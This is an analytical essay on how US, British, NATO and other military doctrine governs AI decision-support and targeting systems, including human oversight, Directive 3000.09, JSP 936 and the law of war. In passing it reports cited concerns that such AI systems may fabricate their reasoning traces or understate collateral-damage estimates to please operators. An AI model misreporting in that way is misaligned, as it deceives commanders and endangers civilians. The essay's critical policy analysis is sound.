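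The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", which had six months to produce a first demonstration. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Agent Network, the most relevant project here, is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth's "decision support" therefore covers both the planning process and the targeting cycle, including the attack itself.

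Hegseth also wants staffs to rebuild their workflows as they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to existing procedures. A headquarters can switch off a decision-support tool and carry on with the old procedure, but it may have no old procedure to return to once it has rebuilt its workflow around the tool.

The memorandum contains the word "human" once, in a quotation about "human flourishing". Hegseth orders metrics for speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, use of AI systems and effect on missions, and intends to allocate future resources mainly by the last two. He does not order a metric for how often officers reject a system's output, or how often they are right to do so. A unit that immediately accepted every recommendation would score well on use and speed. Classified annexes exist and may contain more about oversight.

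Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its users intend. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, evaluation and certification, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. That power appears to cover the weapons reviews in Directive 3000.09, which are a departmental requirement, although Hegseth does not mention them and may not have meant to include them. The secretary would still have to give notice of a waiver under the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

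Two technical orders particularly affect chained systems. The latest models must be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and program managers must buy modular designs in which they can replace one component without the original contractor's help. Modular buying could make a chain safer, because components from different vendors may make different errors. Rapid replacement reduces this benefit. If a headquarters spends three months recording how often its second component rejects the first one's flags, and either model then changes, the record no longer applies to the chain in use.

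The strategy also removes a supplier-imposed constraint by requiring new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic, whose model Claude the department was already using, refused to drop all its restrictions. According to NDTV, the company considered AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

In *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, a commentary for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Lorber (2026) argues that AI has developed from a decision-support tool into "strategic infrastructure", a foundational component of intelligence work, planning and even the chain of command. Hegseth's memorandum supports most of this. Hegseth orders the use of AI in planning and battle management, but he gives no AI system authority over anyone, so the claim about the chain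 of command goes too far. Lorber's evidence that the concept already works in battle comes from press reports on the war with Iran, which a strategy document cannot confirm or refute.

Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, similarly regard the department's 2026 programme as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. That is a fair description of the intention, since Hegseth presents AI as part of how the force decides, although he never writes that it should decide anything alone.

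### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the public knows of it through a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June. The Pentagon also revised the doctrine in September 2024, but the only public edition dates from 2018. Any reading of the new text therefore depends on the isolated passages that Bloomberg's reporters chose to quote.

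A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This text goes further than any other US text towards making AI part of the decision. How far depends on what "actions" means. Requesting another satellite picture of the fuel depot is an action, as are opening a target folder and releasing a bomb. If software opened the folder while an analyst watched, people could still stop the process at several later points, though the software would have determined which site they examined. If software released the bomb, it would be an autonomous weapon. The passages that Bloomberg quotes do not distinguish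 between these cases.

The targeting chapter also uses "in the loop" differently from the Air Force doctrine note. In the note, a human in the loop makes the decision, whereas in the chapter the human starts the process. In the chain that found the depot, software drafted the nomination and a commander approved it. The Air Force would place that commander in the loop. Under the targeting chapter's wording, the system would already count partly as a future one, because no person started the process.

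The Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. Its spokesperson named the AI chapter and fuller treatment of civilian harm as key updates. The doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but Bloomberg could not establish whether it reflects lessons from that war.

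The doctrine also warns that US forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says AI poses moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Whatever tool they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for obeying the law of war. Commanders are therefore accountable for a strike even if software made the choice in practice.

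The same publication is more optimistic about checking, and suggests that AI may compare target data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity". That depends on the platforms making different errors, which is unlikely if the same model interprets the pictures from all of them. Bloomberg also reports that several targeting experts hope AI can fix targeting problems, for example by automatically checking against public sites such as Google Maps and referring anomalies to a person. That would be a better check because a public map, though it can be out of date or wrong, is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a military image classifier.

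Asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is about current practice, so it does not contradict the chapter, which is about the future. It does not specify which decisions are critical. If approving a strike is critical but leaving a site off the list is not, the reply would also be true of the depot chain. As a statement to the press, it is no more binding than the similar assurances of 2024.

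Bloomberg interprets the document as the most explicit sign so far of a Pentagon focus on taking humans out of life-and-death decisions. The quoted words are more tentative, stating that the force "may" need full autonomy. The chapter also does not authorise a commander to use such a system, because Directive 3000.09 takes precedence over doctrine. The chapter is more likely to have a gradual effect, by influencing what staff colleges teach and what the services ask industry to build.

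### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies and outranks the department's own policies. It replaced the memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

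The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two require agencies to obtain the most advanced commercial models "without delay" and adapt them to their needs. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system the forces depend on. Trump's stated reason for objecting to dependence on single vendors is security of supply. Reducing that dependence, like Hegseth's order for modular designs, could also lead to more varied components and so to errors that are less alike.

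The role of AI is clearer in the definitions at the end. Trump defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so no AI system can be part of it. Nothing in the January strategy is as clear. However, the standard for control is modest, requiring only that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system in which AI initiates actions would meet this standard if people monitored them and could intervene. For irreversible actions, such as strikes, the definition would need to specify that people intervene before the action.

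The phrase "human oversight" also occurs once, in a complaint that competitors show little regard for it. The accountability pillar holds commanders at every level responsible for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but it does not mention the use of force. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC considers even the commitments on rights to be lip service.

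Other orders may matter more in practice. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, and 90 days to draw up a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range. If the methods test each model separately, they will miss the errors that arise when one model's output becomes another's input. Developers could find such errors at a test range by running a whole chain of models against sites whose true use they knew.

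Trump also ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. No updated directive appears to be public, so the department may have missed the deadline or met it without publishing the result. The department does sometimes withhold unclassified texts, as it did with the April targeting doctrine.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

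Much of the interest in the update concerns a gap in the existing directive. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute the omission to a presumption that these systems preserve human judgement because they shape the use of force without carrying it out. They think this is mistaken because the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

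Their example shows how this could happen with people involved throughout. AI agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social-media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They make a real decision, but the system supplies both figures, and the directive does not require anyone to review how it produces them.

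There is a reasonable case for limiting the directive to weapons. The department wrote it to stop weapons from attacking unintended targets, and planning software cannot fire a missile. AI-DSS is also a broad category, and if officials had to review every translation program and map display as they review a weapon, they would have little time for the dangerous systems. A defender could add that existing controls still apply, since a validation board checks each target against the law of war regardless of how it was identified.

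The existing controls offer less protection than this suggests. A board that reads a folder compiled by the chain has no separate evidence to check it against and never sees the sites that the chain dropped. The argument from purpose also has a weakness, because the department's 2012 list of causes of unintended engagements included human error and failures of human-machine interaction. Both may be present when a rushed officer approves a false nomination, even though no weapon has malfunctioned.

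The breadth of the category is a better reason for caution, but it supports a narrower rule rather than no rule. The department could exempt stand-alone tools and review only systems whose components use one another's outputs and determine which options a commander sees. It would still need to define such systems carefully, because a contractor could describe one as several separate products.

Proposals for closing the gap differ in how much they would change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, would rewrite the definition to treat the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The new definition would have to specify whether ranking targets for a commander counts as selecting them. If it does, the definition would cover the depot chain. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan,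 2026) argues for updating the current definitions instead.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding guidelines on AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) to the directive. The guidelines would make a named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. They would also require operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, systems to keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers to review AI-DSS as a "means or method of warfare".

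Naming an accountable person is easy, but it does not make that person better informed. Review at every stage would catch some false nominations, but it would also slow the system down, which removes part of the reason for buying it, and reviewers would still not see what the system had left out. To cover omissions, the guidelines would also have to require someone to sample the rejected sites. Records of reasoning help only if they show the real reasons, and CSET's warning about fabricated justifications applies here. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the department's purchasing standards could require "faithful" traces, but a contract clause cannot solve the research problem of checking whether a trace is faithful.

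The department has already written a binding rule about unreliable AI output. *Accelerated Mission Software*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, classifies AI-written code as "unverified input". MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that such code must undergo the same or similar review and testing as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

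Target recommendations would benefit from a similar rule. The published strategy and the presidential memorandum contain none, and the nearest equivalent, the targeting doctrine's caution about over-reliance, is only advice. The record of models would be particularly useful, because an officer who could see that a detector and a fusion component came from the same base model would know to give their agreement less weight. The instruction might require a person to review AI-written code inside a targeting system, but it would not apply to the list of targets that the finished system produces.

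### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a four-star officer would lead the command, which would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military. The last new command before it, for space, dates from 2019.

So far the command is mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that confirms approval of the mission and sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing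 law and notify Congress, although the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation.

The approved mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", in effect drones and other robotic systems. Like Directive 3000.09, it therefore treats autonomy as a feature of machines that move and shoot. Software that ranks targets for a human commander would apparently remain outside the mission, even though the January strategy includes a separate project for such software.

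### Doctrine written with AI

The US Army also uses AI to help write doctrine. In 2026 its Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, which produces the Army's basic manuals, was training its writers to use approved language-model tools. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* reports that the writers use them to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, improve grammar and generate ideas. One writer, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, gave a tool some initial thoughts, got three paragraphs back and kept one sentence, which he thought was powerful.

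The Army's use of AI tools to help writers is decision support in the ordinary sense. The writer asks for something, can check the answer against the source, and discards most of it. The Army acknowledges, however, that the tools invent facts and confuse sources. In one case, a tool used to prepare a test on doctrine drew on an outdated manual, and the mistake was noticed only because the person writing the test was an expert on the subject.

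Richard Creed, the directorate's head, promises that humans will review every line a model produces, but says this works only if "your people know their business". Current reviewers can meet that condition because they learned the subject before the tools arrived. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. They add that an AI-DSS rewarded for agreeing with existing doctrine could perform badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. If the model that helped draft a manual also underlies the planning tool that follows it, the manual may not give officers an independent check on the tool's advice.

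## Doctrine and policy texts of other armed forces

The United States has published no binding rule written specifically for software that plans operations or ranks targets. The United Kingdom has one in the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. NATO has principles that its members promise to follow. The best-known French and Chinese statements are about autonomous weapons or the future of war and have little to do with staff work.

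How much each of these texts matters to a headquarters depends on whether it is binding, what role it gives AI, who is accountable for the result, and what it requires before a system is used.

### The British directive

JSP 936 is policy. Where the ministry writes "must", its staff have no choice. Where it writes "should", they follow good practice as far as the circumstances allow. (The ministry had explored human-machine teaming in a concept note in 2018, but concept notes bind nobody.)

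The directive covers software that develops courses of action, divides tasks between crewed and uncrewed units, or plans logistics. It also covers image recognition for surveillance, so it would apply to both the first and last steps of the process that found the fuel depot. Common office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot are exempt if their output carries little risk.

The ministry divides AI into robotic systems, which usually move, and digital systems, which give information to a person or another system. It expects errors in digital systems to be subtler because nothing physical happens. For example, a language model's believable but wrong output could lead an operator to make a poor decision. US policy on autonomy in weapons has no equivalent warning.

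Some provisions come close to the tests for interdependent systems. When AI gives an operator "advice", the project team should identify other sources of the same information to gauge the AI's influence. When one AI component interacts with others, the team should understand how it behaves within the whole arrangement. The team must also consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures". Only this last provision is compulsory, and a team that has considered such failures can still field the system. The depot chain's team would have to consider how a mislabelled dairy would affect the target list, but it would not have to give the commander a second source.

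The ministry is firmer on authority. It bases its policy on "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than the US one. But it says that commanders and others achieve this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves the ministry to decide how much involvement each context needs. Teams must analyse which functions to assign to people and which to machines, and show that there is no "accountability gap". Responsibility extends beyond the operator to, for example, whoever was in charge of the training data. This addresses DiNapoli's complaint that terms such as "in the loop" draw attention away from designers.

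The directive sets a looser standard for explanation. The ministry concedes that it may be impossible to explain an individual output in terms people can understand, and argues that effectiveness and performance are what matter, so testing is critical. Test results are a reasonable basis for buying a system, but they are less useful to a commander, who has to approve strikes one at a time and cannot tell from good average performance whether a particular site is a military target or a dairy.

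Testing can at least show whether human staffs do any better than AI. Where AI supplements or replaces human decision-making, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable, and the ministry suggests showing that the new arrangement performs at least as well overall as the old one. Few headquarters probably have a performance target for the courses of action their staff officers develop, so someone would first have to measure how good those are.

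### Approval and the assumption inside it

Before a British project goes ahead, its team must assess and rate the ethical risk of each use of AI. The most serious cases go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Cases rated "major" go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation running the project can handle moderate and minor cases itself.

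The rating depends on residual risk, which the ministry defines as the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". This is standard practice in risk management, but it causes a problem when the control is a person. Suppose a team rates the depot chain as critical without controls, because a false nomination could kill civilians. The team then lists a control, a commander who reviews every nomination, and rates the chain as though that review always worked. The rating might fall to moderate, and the organisation that wants the system could then approve it. But the team has assumed that hurried commanders catch false nominations, which is in doubt. The ministry gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects" (in practice, strikes), which may cover such a case, though it is unclear whether drafting a nomination would count.

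A better procedure would be to rate the system twice, once with the review working and once with the reviewer accepting everything. The difference between the ratings would show how much depends on one person's alertness.

The directive also sets some requirements that apply after approval. If an operating system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Each major defence organisation must also provide an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. UK Defence Journal reported in 2025 that all of these organisations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that suitable assurance is in place.

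In a cover note, the ministry calls the directive in many respects an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished, and asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and examines the practical difficulties of applying them.

### The Digital Targeting Web

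The directive's first large test will be the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect British sensors, headquarters and weapons. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's competition notice, *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2*, gives a budget of more than £1 billion and delivery in 2027. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the government allocated a further £1.8 billion in June 2026 and described the web as resting on "world leading AI and software".

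The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes targeting as "the command process" that links understanding, decision-making and action. This is a conventional description that leaves the commander at the centre. The programme's slides for industry, which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London obtained for its study *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), are much less conventional and include the strategic principle "automation by default, human by exception".

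JSP 936 would override the slides, which are neither doctrine nor policy, but the two could be compatible. If automation by default means that software assigns the nearest drone to look at a new radio signal, few people would object. If it means that a nomination proceeds towards a strike unless somebody stops it, the commander has moved from in the loop to on the loop.

Much depends on what counts as an exception. Software would probably have to identify the exceptions, since people aren't meant to review every case, and low confidence is the obvious trigger. But a mistake that the components share, as with the dairy, would have high confidence and so wouldn't be flagged. Sending a person a random sample of ordinary cases, regardless of confidence, would catch some of these mistakes.

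Another principle on the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think this misunderstands what safeguards are for. They argue that legal reviews and technical checks add steps, and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. The comparison is fair for a lawyer's review of a strike during the operation, but less fair for work done beforehand. Testing a detector thoroughly in peacetime adds no steps to the targeting cycle in war, and may save time if officers then have fewer bad nominations to reject. The principle becomes dangerous when a check can only happen at the moment of decision, because people who judge checks by speed will be tempted to drop that one.

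The slides also include a goal, expressed as a number of targets in a given time. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, an earlier commentary, criticised the lack of outcome metrics. A count of targets does not fill that gap, since a force can strike many targets without achieving what its commander wanted.

### Procedure and delegation lag behind

A scenario from Tollast and colleagues helps show why this automation is attractive. The head of the British Army wants a brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. One such army has 170 drone crews, whose control stations emit signals. Divisional headquarters and supply units add at least 40 to 45 possible targets, not counting air-defence radars and guns. Together these could amount to thousands of objects, some beside civilians and some decoys that emit false signals.

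Software can sort such signals much faster than people can, but it can also mistake decoys for real targets. If the web automatically sends a drone to inspect each promising signal, an enemy with cheap transmitters can keep the drones busy. Tollast and colleagues conclude that people will have to make many of these decisions in several stages, which limits how much faster targeting can become.

One European general has been quoted as wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If an officer spent ten minutes checking each, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters could find 60 people, but a force that bought the software to reduce its targeting staff would not want to. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, expresses hope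 for a more than tenfold increase in capacity without more human targeteers. If the same number of people still had to look at every target, each target would get less than a tenth of the attention it gets now.

Existing rules allow commanders to delegate, and British procedures already specify who holds authority to engage which targets. Tollast and colleagues attribute the reluctance to delegate to habit. During two decades of counter-terrorism, ministers and senior officials became used to personal involvement in sensitive strikes, which they could manage when planning took weeks. With hundreds of strikes a day and jammed communications, mid-level and even junior commanders would have to approve most of them. Political pressure discourages such delegation. An official told the researchers that damage assessment is now "instantaneous on social media", so ministers face demands to account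 for a strike almost as soon as it happens.

If ministers will not let a major approve strikes, but there are too many for them to approve themselves, software thresholds and rankings that someone set earlier will tend to determine which strikes go ahead, even if nobody chose to give the software that authority. Officials can avoid this by writing down, before a war, which decisions a junior officer may take alone and how much risk to civilians that officer may accept. Tollast and colleagues similarly urge ministers who remain uncomfortable with delegating to set more precise parameters.

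British officials disagree about how much will change. One senior policymaker told the researchers that modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Practitioners were unsure how their own jobs would change. Some also doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards against an enemy who ignores them.

These findings come from interviews and conversations with unnamed people, so readers cannot tell how common such views are. Four companies with an interest in digital defence supported the project: Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales. However, the study's main argument, that armed forces should manage their expectations of the technology, does little to help these companies sell it.

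### NATO's principles and its older doctrine

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Such a strategy is a political commitment. The allies promised to follow six Principles of Responsible Use in the AI applications they develop and consider for deployment (NATO, 2022). The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They do not distinguish between planning software and weapons, so they apply equally to both.

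NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps allies put the principles into practice. NATO describes it as a forum and focal point, and according to JSP 936 it has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The board cannot forbid a member to use a system, a power that remains with national governments.

NATO's definition of autonomy covers more than its principles do. As JSP 936 quotes it, autonomy is a system's ability to respond to uncertain situations by "independently composing and selecting among different courses of action". A planning chain that wrote twenty options for taking the port and showed the commander three would do much of this without moving or firing anything. Read literally, the definition covers staff work as well as weapons. If US officials applied it to Directive 3000.09, the directive's main gap would be much harder to defend.

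Allied doctrine lags behind developments in AI. The public edition of NATO's joint targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, dates from November 2021, before language models were in general use, and British targeting policy still relies on it. JAPCC lists "the relationship of the human to AI in tactical targeting" among the major issues that doctrine and policy have yet to address, along with the balance between central and local targeting. JAPCC also wants commanders to think of the whole targeting enterprise as a weapon system. This idea is meant to increase lethality, but it resembles the CSIS proposal to redefine the kill chain.

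The centre that published the article by van Rijn and colleagues has also studied how far commanders would hand over decisions. It found that the technology for fully autonomous, mainly tactical systems existed, but that commanders wanted to make the final decision themselves. This preference could weaken under pressure.

NATO's revised strategy includes making AI systems across the alliance more interoperable among its priorities (NATO, 2024). Tollast and colleagues give a good reason for this. One ally might know that a site is dangerous to strike because of nearby civilians, while another ally's unconnected system lists it as a legitimate target. Connected systems could pass on the warning, but they could also pass on a mistake. JSP 936 partly guards against this by requiring a British senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI or data meets British policy before British forces use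 it. It is doubtful that anyone could do this for a target nomination that arrives in the middle of a battle.

### France, Germany and China

*European Digital Defence Priorities in an Uncertain World* (Sylvia, 2025) compares the digital defence plans of five European countries, including France and Germany. Such plans describe what a force wants to buy and usually include little about who will make decisions once it has the equipment. France and Germany also published concept papers on military AI in 2019, France through a ministerial task force and Germany through the army office that develops concepts. Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, said that year that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. Her statement clearly applies to weapons, but a system that ranks targets for a French general would not breach it.

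In China, the central official term is usually translated as "intelligentized" warfare, meaning war in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. The government's 2019 defence white paper describes intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", a forecast that does not allocate authority between commanders and machines. The clearest official limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Their statement does not cover conventional targeting or planning.

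Individual Chinese officers and scholars write far more freely about AI in command, but their articles are not doctrine, even when a military press publishes them. Quoting one of these articles as "China's doctrine" is the same mistake as treating the British industry slides as policy.

### Mission command

Most Western forces aspire to mission command, in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. NATO defines it as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, objects that this wording delegates only execution, as even Russia's rigid "detailed command" does. In the older Prussian understanding, the superior centralises only the intent, and the subordinate decides as well as acts. Boyd, who devised the observe-orient-decide-act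 loop, compared the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose and receives wide freedom in how to do it.

Armies delegated decisions partly because nineteenth-century technology let them move too fast and over too great a distance for one general to direct. If AI removes that difficulty, the case for delegation looks weaker. A general with a live picture of every company can correct a captain's route from a hundred kilometres away, and will be tempted to. Sometimes the general would be right to intervene, because only a higher headquarters may know that a bridge has to survive for next week's advance, or that three units are about to fire at the same radar. Tollast and colleagues add that brigades with longer-range weapons might use them on nearby drone crews while the railway that supplies those crews keeps running. But the French Army has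 warned that "centralising digital tools" can slow or discourage initiative by subordinates.

Others expect AI to support delegation. When the enemy jams radios or attacks networks, headquarters lose contact with their units, but a small unit with software on its own vehicles can still combine the pictures from its drones and compare options without waiting for a distant staff. On this view, AI gives a captain something like the analytical support that only a general used to have. The Defence Horizon article recommends that commanders move between central and local control as the operation requires, with more central control in campaign planning and more local control in combat. Its model for this has three axes, which are the degree of centralisation, the level of command and the type of AI. The model helps to describe a change of approach but does not include a rule for when to make one.

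The arguments mostly concern who has formal authority, but commanders with that authority may still rely on judgements built into shared software. Suppose two battalion commanders receive the same order to help secure the port and are completely free to decide how. Both use a planning tool whose weights for speed, risk and ammunition were set by headquarters. The tool ranks a night landing first, and both choose it. Each would say that the decision was their own, yet headquarters has got the same plan from both without ordering it, and an enemy who understood the tool could predict both landings. According to the article, junior leaders under time pressure will probably follow AI recommendations without much scrutiny. If so, giving them more authority may in practice give more control to whoever set the weights.

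A headquarters can reduce this risk by sending subordinates its intent and constraints without a ranking of options, and by letting them change the tool's weights and read the options it discarded. If subordinates almost never depart from the tool's first suggestion, the force is practising central command, regardless of its doctrine.

The article suggests that Western forces may be particularly well placed to use AI this way because of their tradition of delegation. This is less convincing given the British evidence that ministers struggle to delegate decisions on single strikes. The article also notes that Chinese military thinkers have recently argued for more local initiative with the help of new technology. This is an interpretation of individual writers, not evidence of how Chinese units behave, but it suggests that neither side's habits are fixed.

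### The texts compared

| Text | Kind of document | AI's role | Who holds authority | Required before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's AI strategy and principles | Political commitment | Any defence application | National governments | Accordance with six principles |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Binding policy | Robotic systems and digital systems, including planning tools | Named people, through "context-appropriate" involvement | Risk assessment, rating and approval |
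| Digital Targeting Web slides (UK) | Programme aims shown to industry | Automation by default | People, "by exception" | Checks that do not slow the tempo |
| Parly's statement (France, 2019) | Ministerial statement | Weapons | People, for life-and-death decisions | Not specified |
| Defence white paper (China, 2019) | Official forecast | A feature of future war | Not specified | Not specified |

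The British row looks the strongest partly because Britain has published so much of its directive, JSP 936. However, the second part is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for teams developing military AI. That part contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, so outsiders can see who approves a "critical" system but not how a team arrives at that rating. In the published part, the ministry has replaced references to its internal rules with the words "extant internal policy". Britain's main targeting policy, JSP 900, is public in a redacted copy released under freedom of information law.

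NATO also disclosed little when it announced its revised AI strategy. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that day that the full document was unreleased and that the official summary gave few details. China's armed forces have had an outline doctrine for joint operations since 2020 but have not published its text. A force that publishes little may have strict rules or none, so the lack of a published text is poor evidence of either.

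Translation adds a different uncertainty. The official English version of the Chinese white paper uses "intelligent" warfare, but the Chinese word, *zhinenghua*, has a suffix like "-ise", which suggests a process under way. Similarly, NATO uses "mission command" for the German *Auftragstaktik*, but according to the Defence Horizon article, the alliance's definition encourages officers to delegate less than the Prussian original did. Two allies could therefore both promise that AI will support mission command, even if one would let a captain reject the software's plan and the other would require the captain to carry it out.

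## Legal and ethical argument

International humanitarian law binds a captain who carries out the software's plan, whatever doctrine allows. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic targeting rules as customary law. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, explain in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that the rules on attacks apply only to acts of violence against the adversary. Ranking targets with software is not such an act, so the rules apply to the strike that follows and bind the people who plan it or decide on it.

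### What the law asks a commander to know

Under the duty of distinction, a force may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian. Somebody therefore has to know what the site is, what it currently contributes to the enemy, and how much doubt remains.

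An analyst with a stand-alone classifier can find out all of this by looking at the picture and asking colleagues. In the chain that found the fuel depot, the commander sees any doubt only as a confidence score. A score of 0.93 may mean only that the tanks look much like the fuel tanks in the training data, and a dairy's tanks would too. The fusion component's averaging may also have hidden a good reason for doubt, such as lorries always arriving just after the morning milking.

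The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander must estimate both and compare them, although the protocol offers no common unit. A stand-alone program for estimating collateral damage estimates only the civilian harm and leaves the comparison to a person. A chain that ranks options by expected effect, speed and risk has already weighed these factors against each other. The commander might see a depot ranked second without learning that it would have ranked ninth if civilian harm had been given more weight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that AI decision-support systems may produce the answers operators want, for example by understating collateral damage when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

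Precaution is the most practical of the duties. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off a strike if the target turns out to be civilian. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must also choose the one expected to endanger civilians least, which requires knowing the alternatives. Suppose a commander sees only the top three options and strikes the depot, when the fourth option was a pumping station in empty country whose loss would have hurt the enemy's fuel supply just as much. The commander cannot follow the rule and will not realise that the strike broke it. This problem is less likely with a stand-alone classifier, because the staff still draw up the list of options and the commander can ask them about it.

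None of this makes a chain unlawful in itself. The law has never required commanders to inspect targets personally. Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Pouw and Pijpers add that lawyers disputed terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" long before AI, and that the rules are deliberately abstract so they can cover new technology. A commander may rely on a chain, just as on a staff officer's report, if the reliance is reasonable.

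Whether a commander can reasonably rely on the chain's output depends on how the chain performs where the commander is using it, not on a vendor's general accuracy figure. What information counts as "available" is also less clear than it used to be. The original picture of the dairy is in a database, four components earlier in the chain. A commander with ten minutes to decide might reasonably not look at it, but one with two days would find that hard to justify.

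### Weapon reviews and software that only recommends

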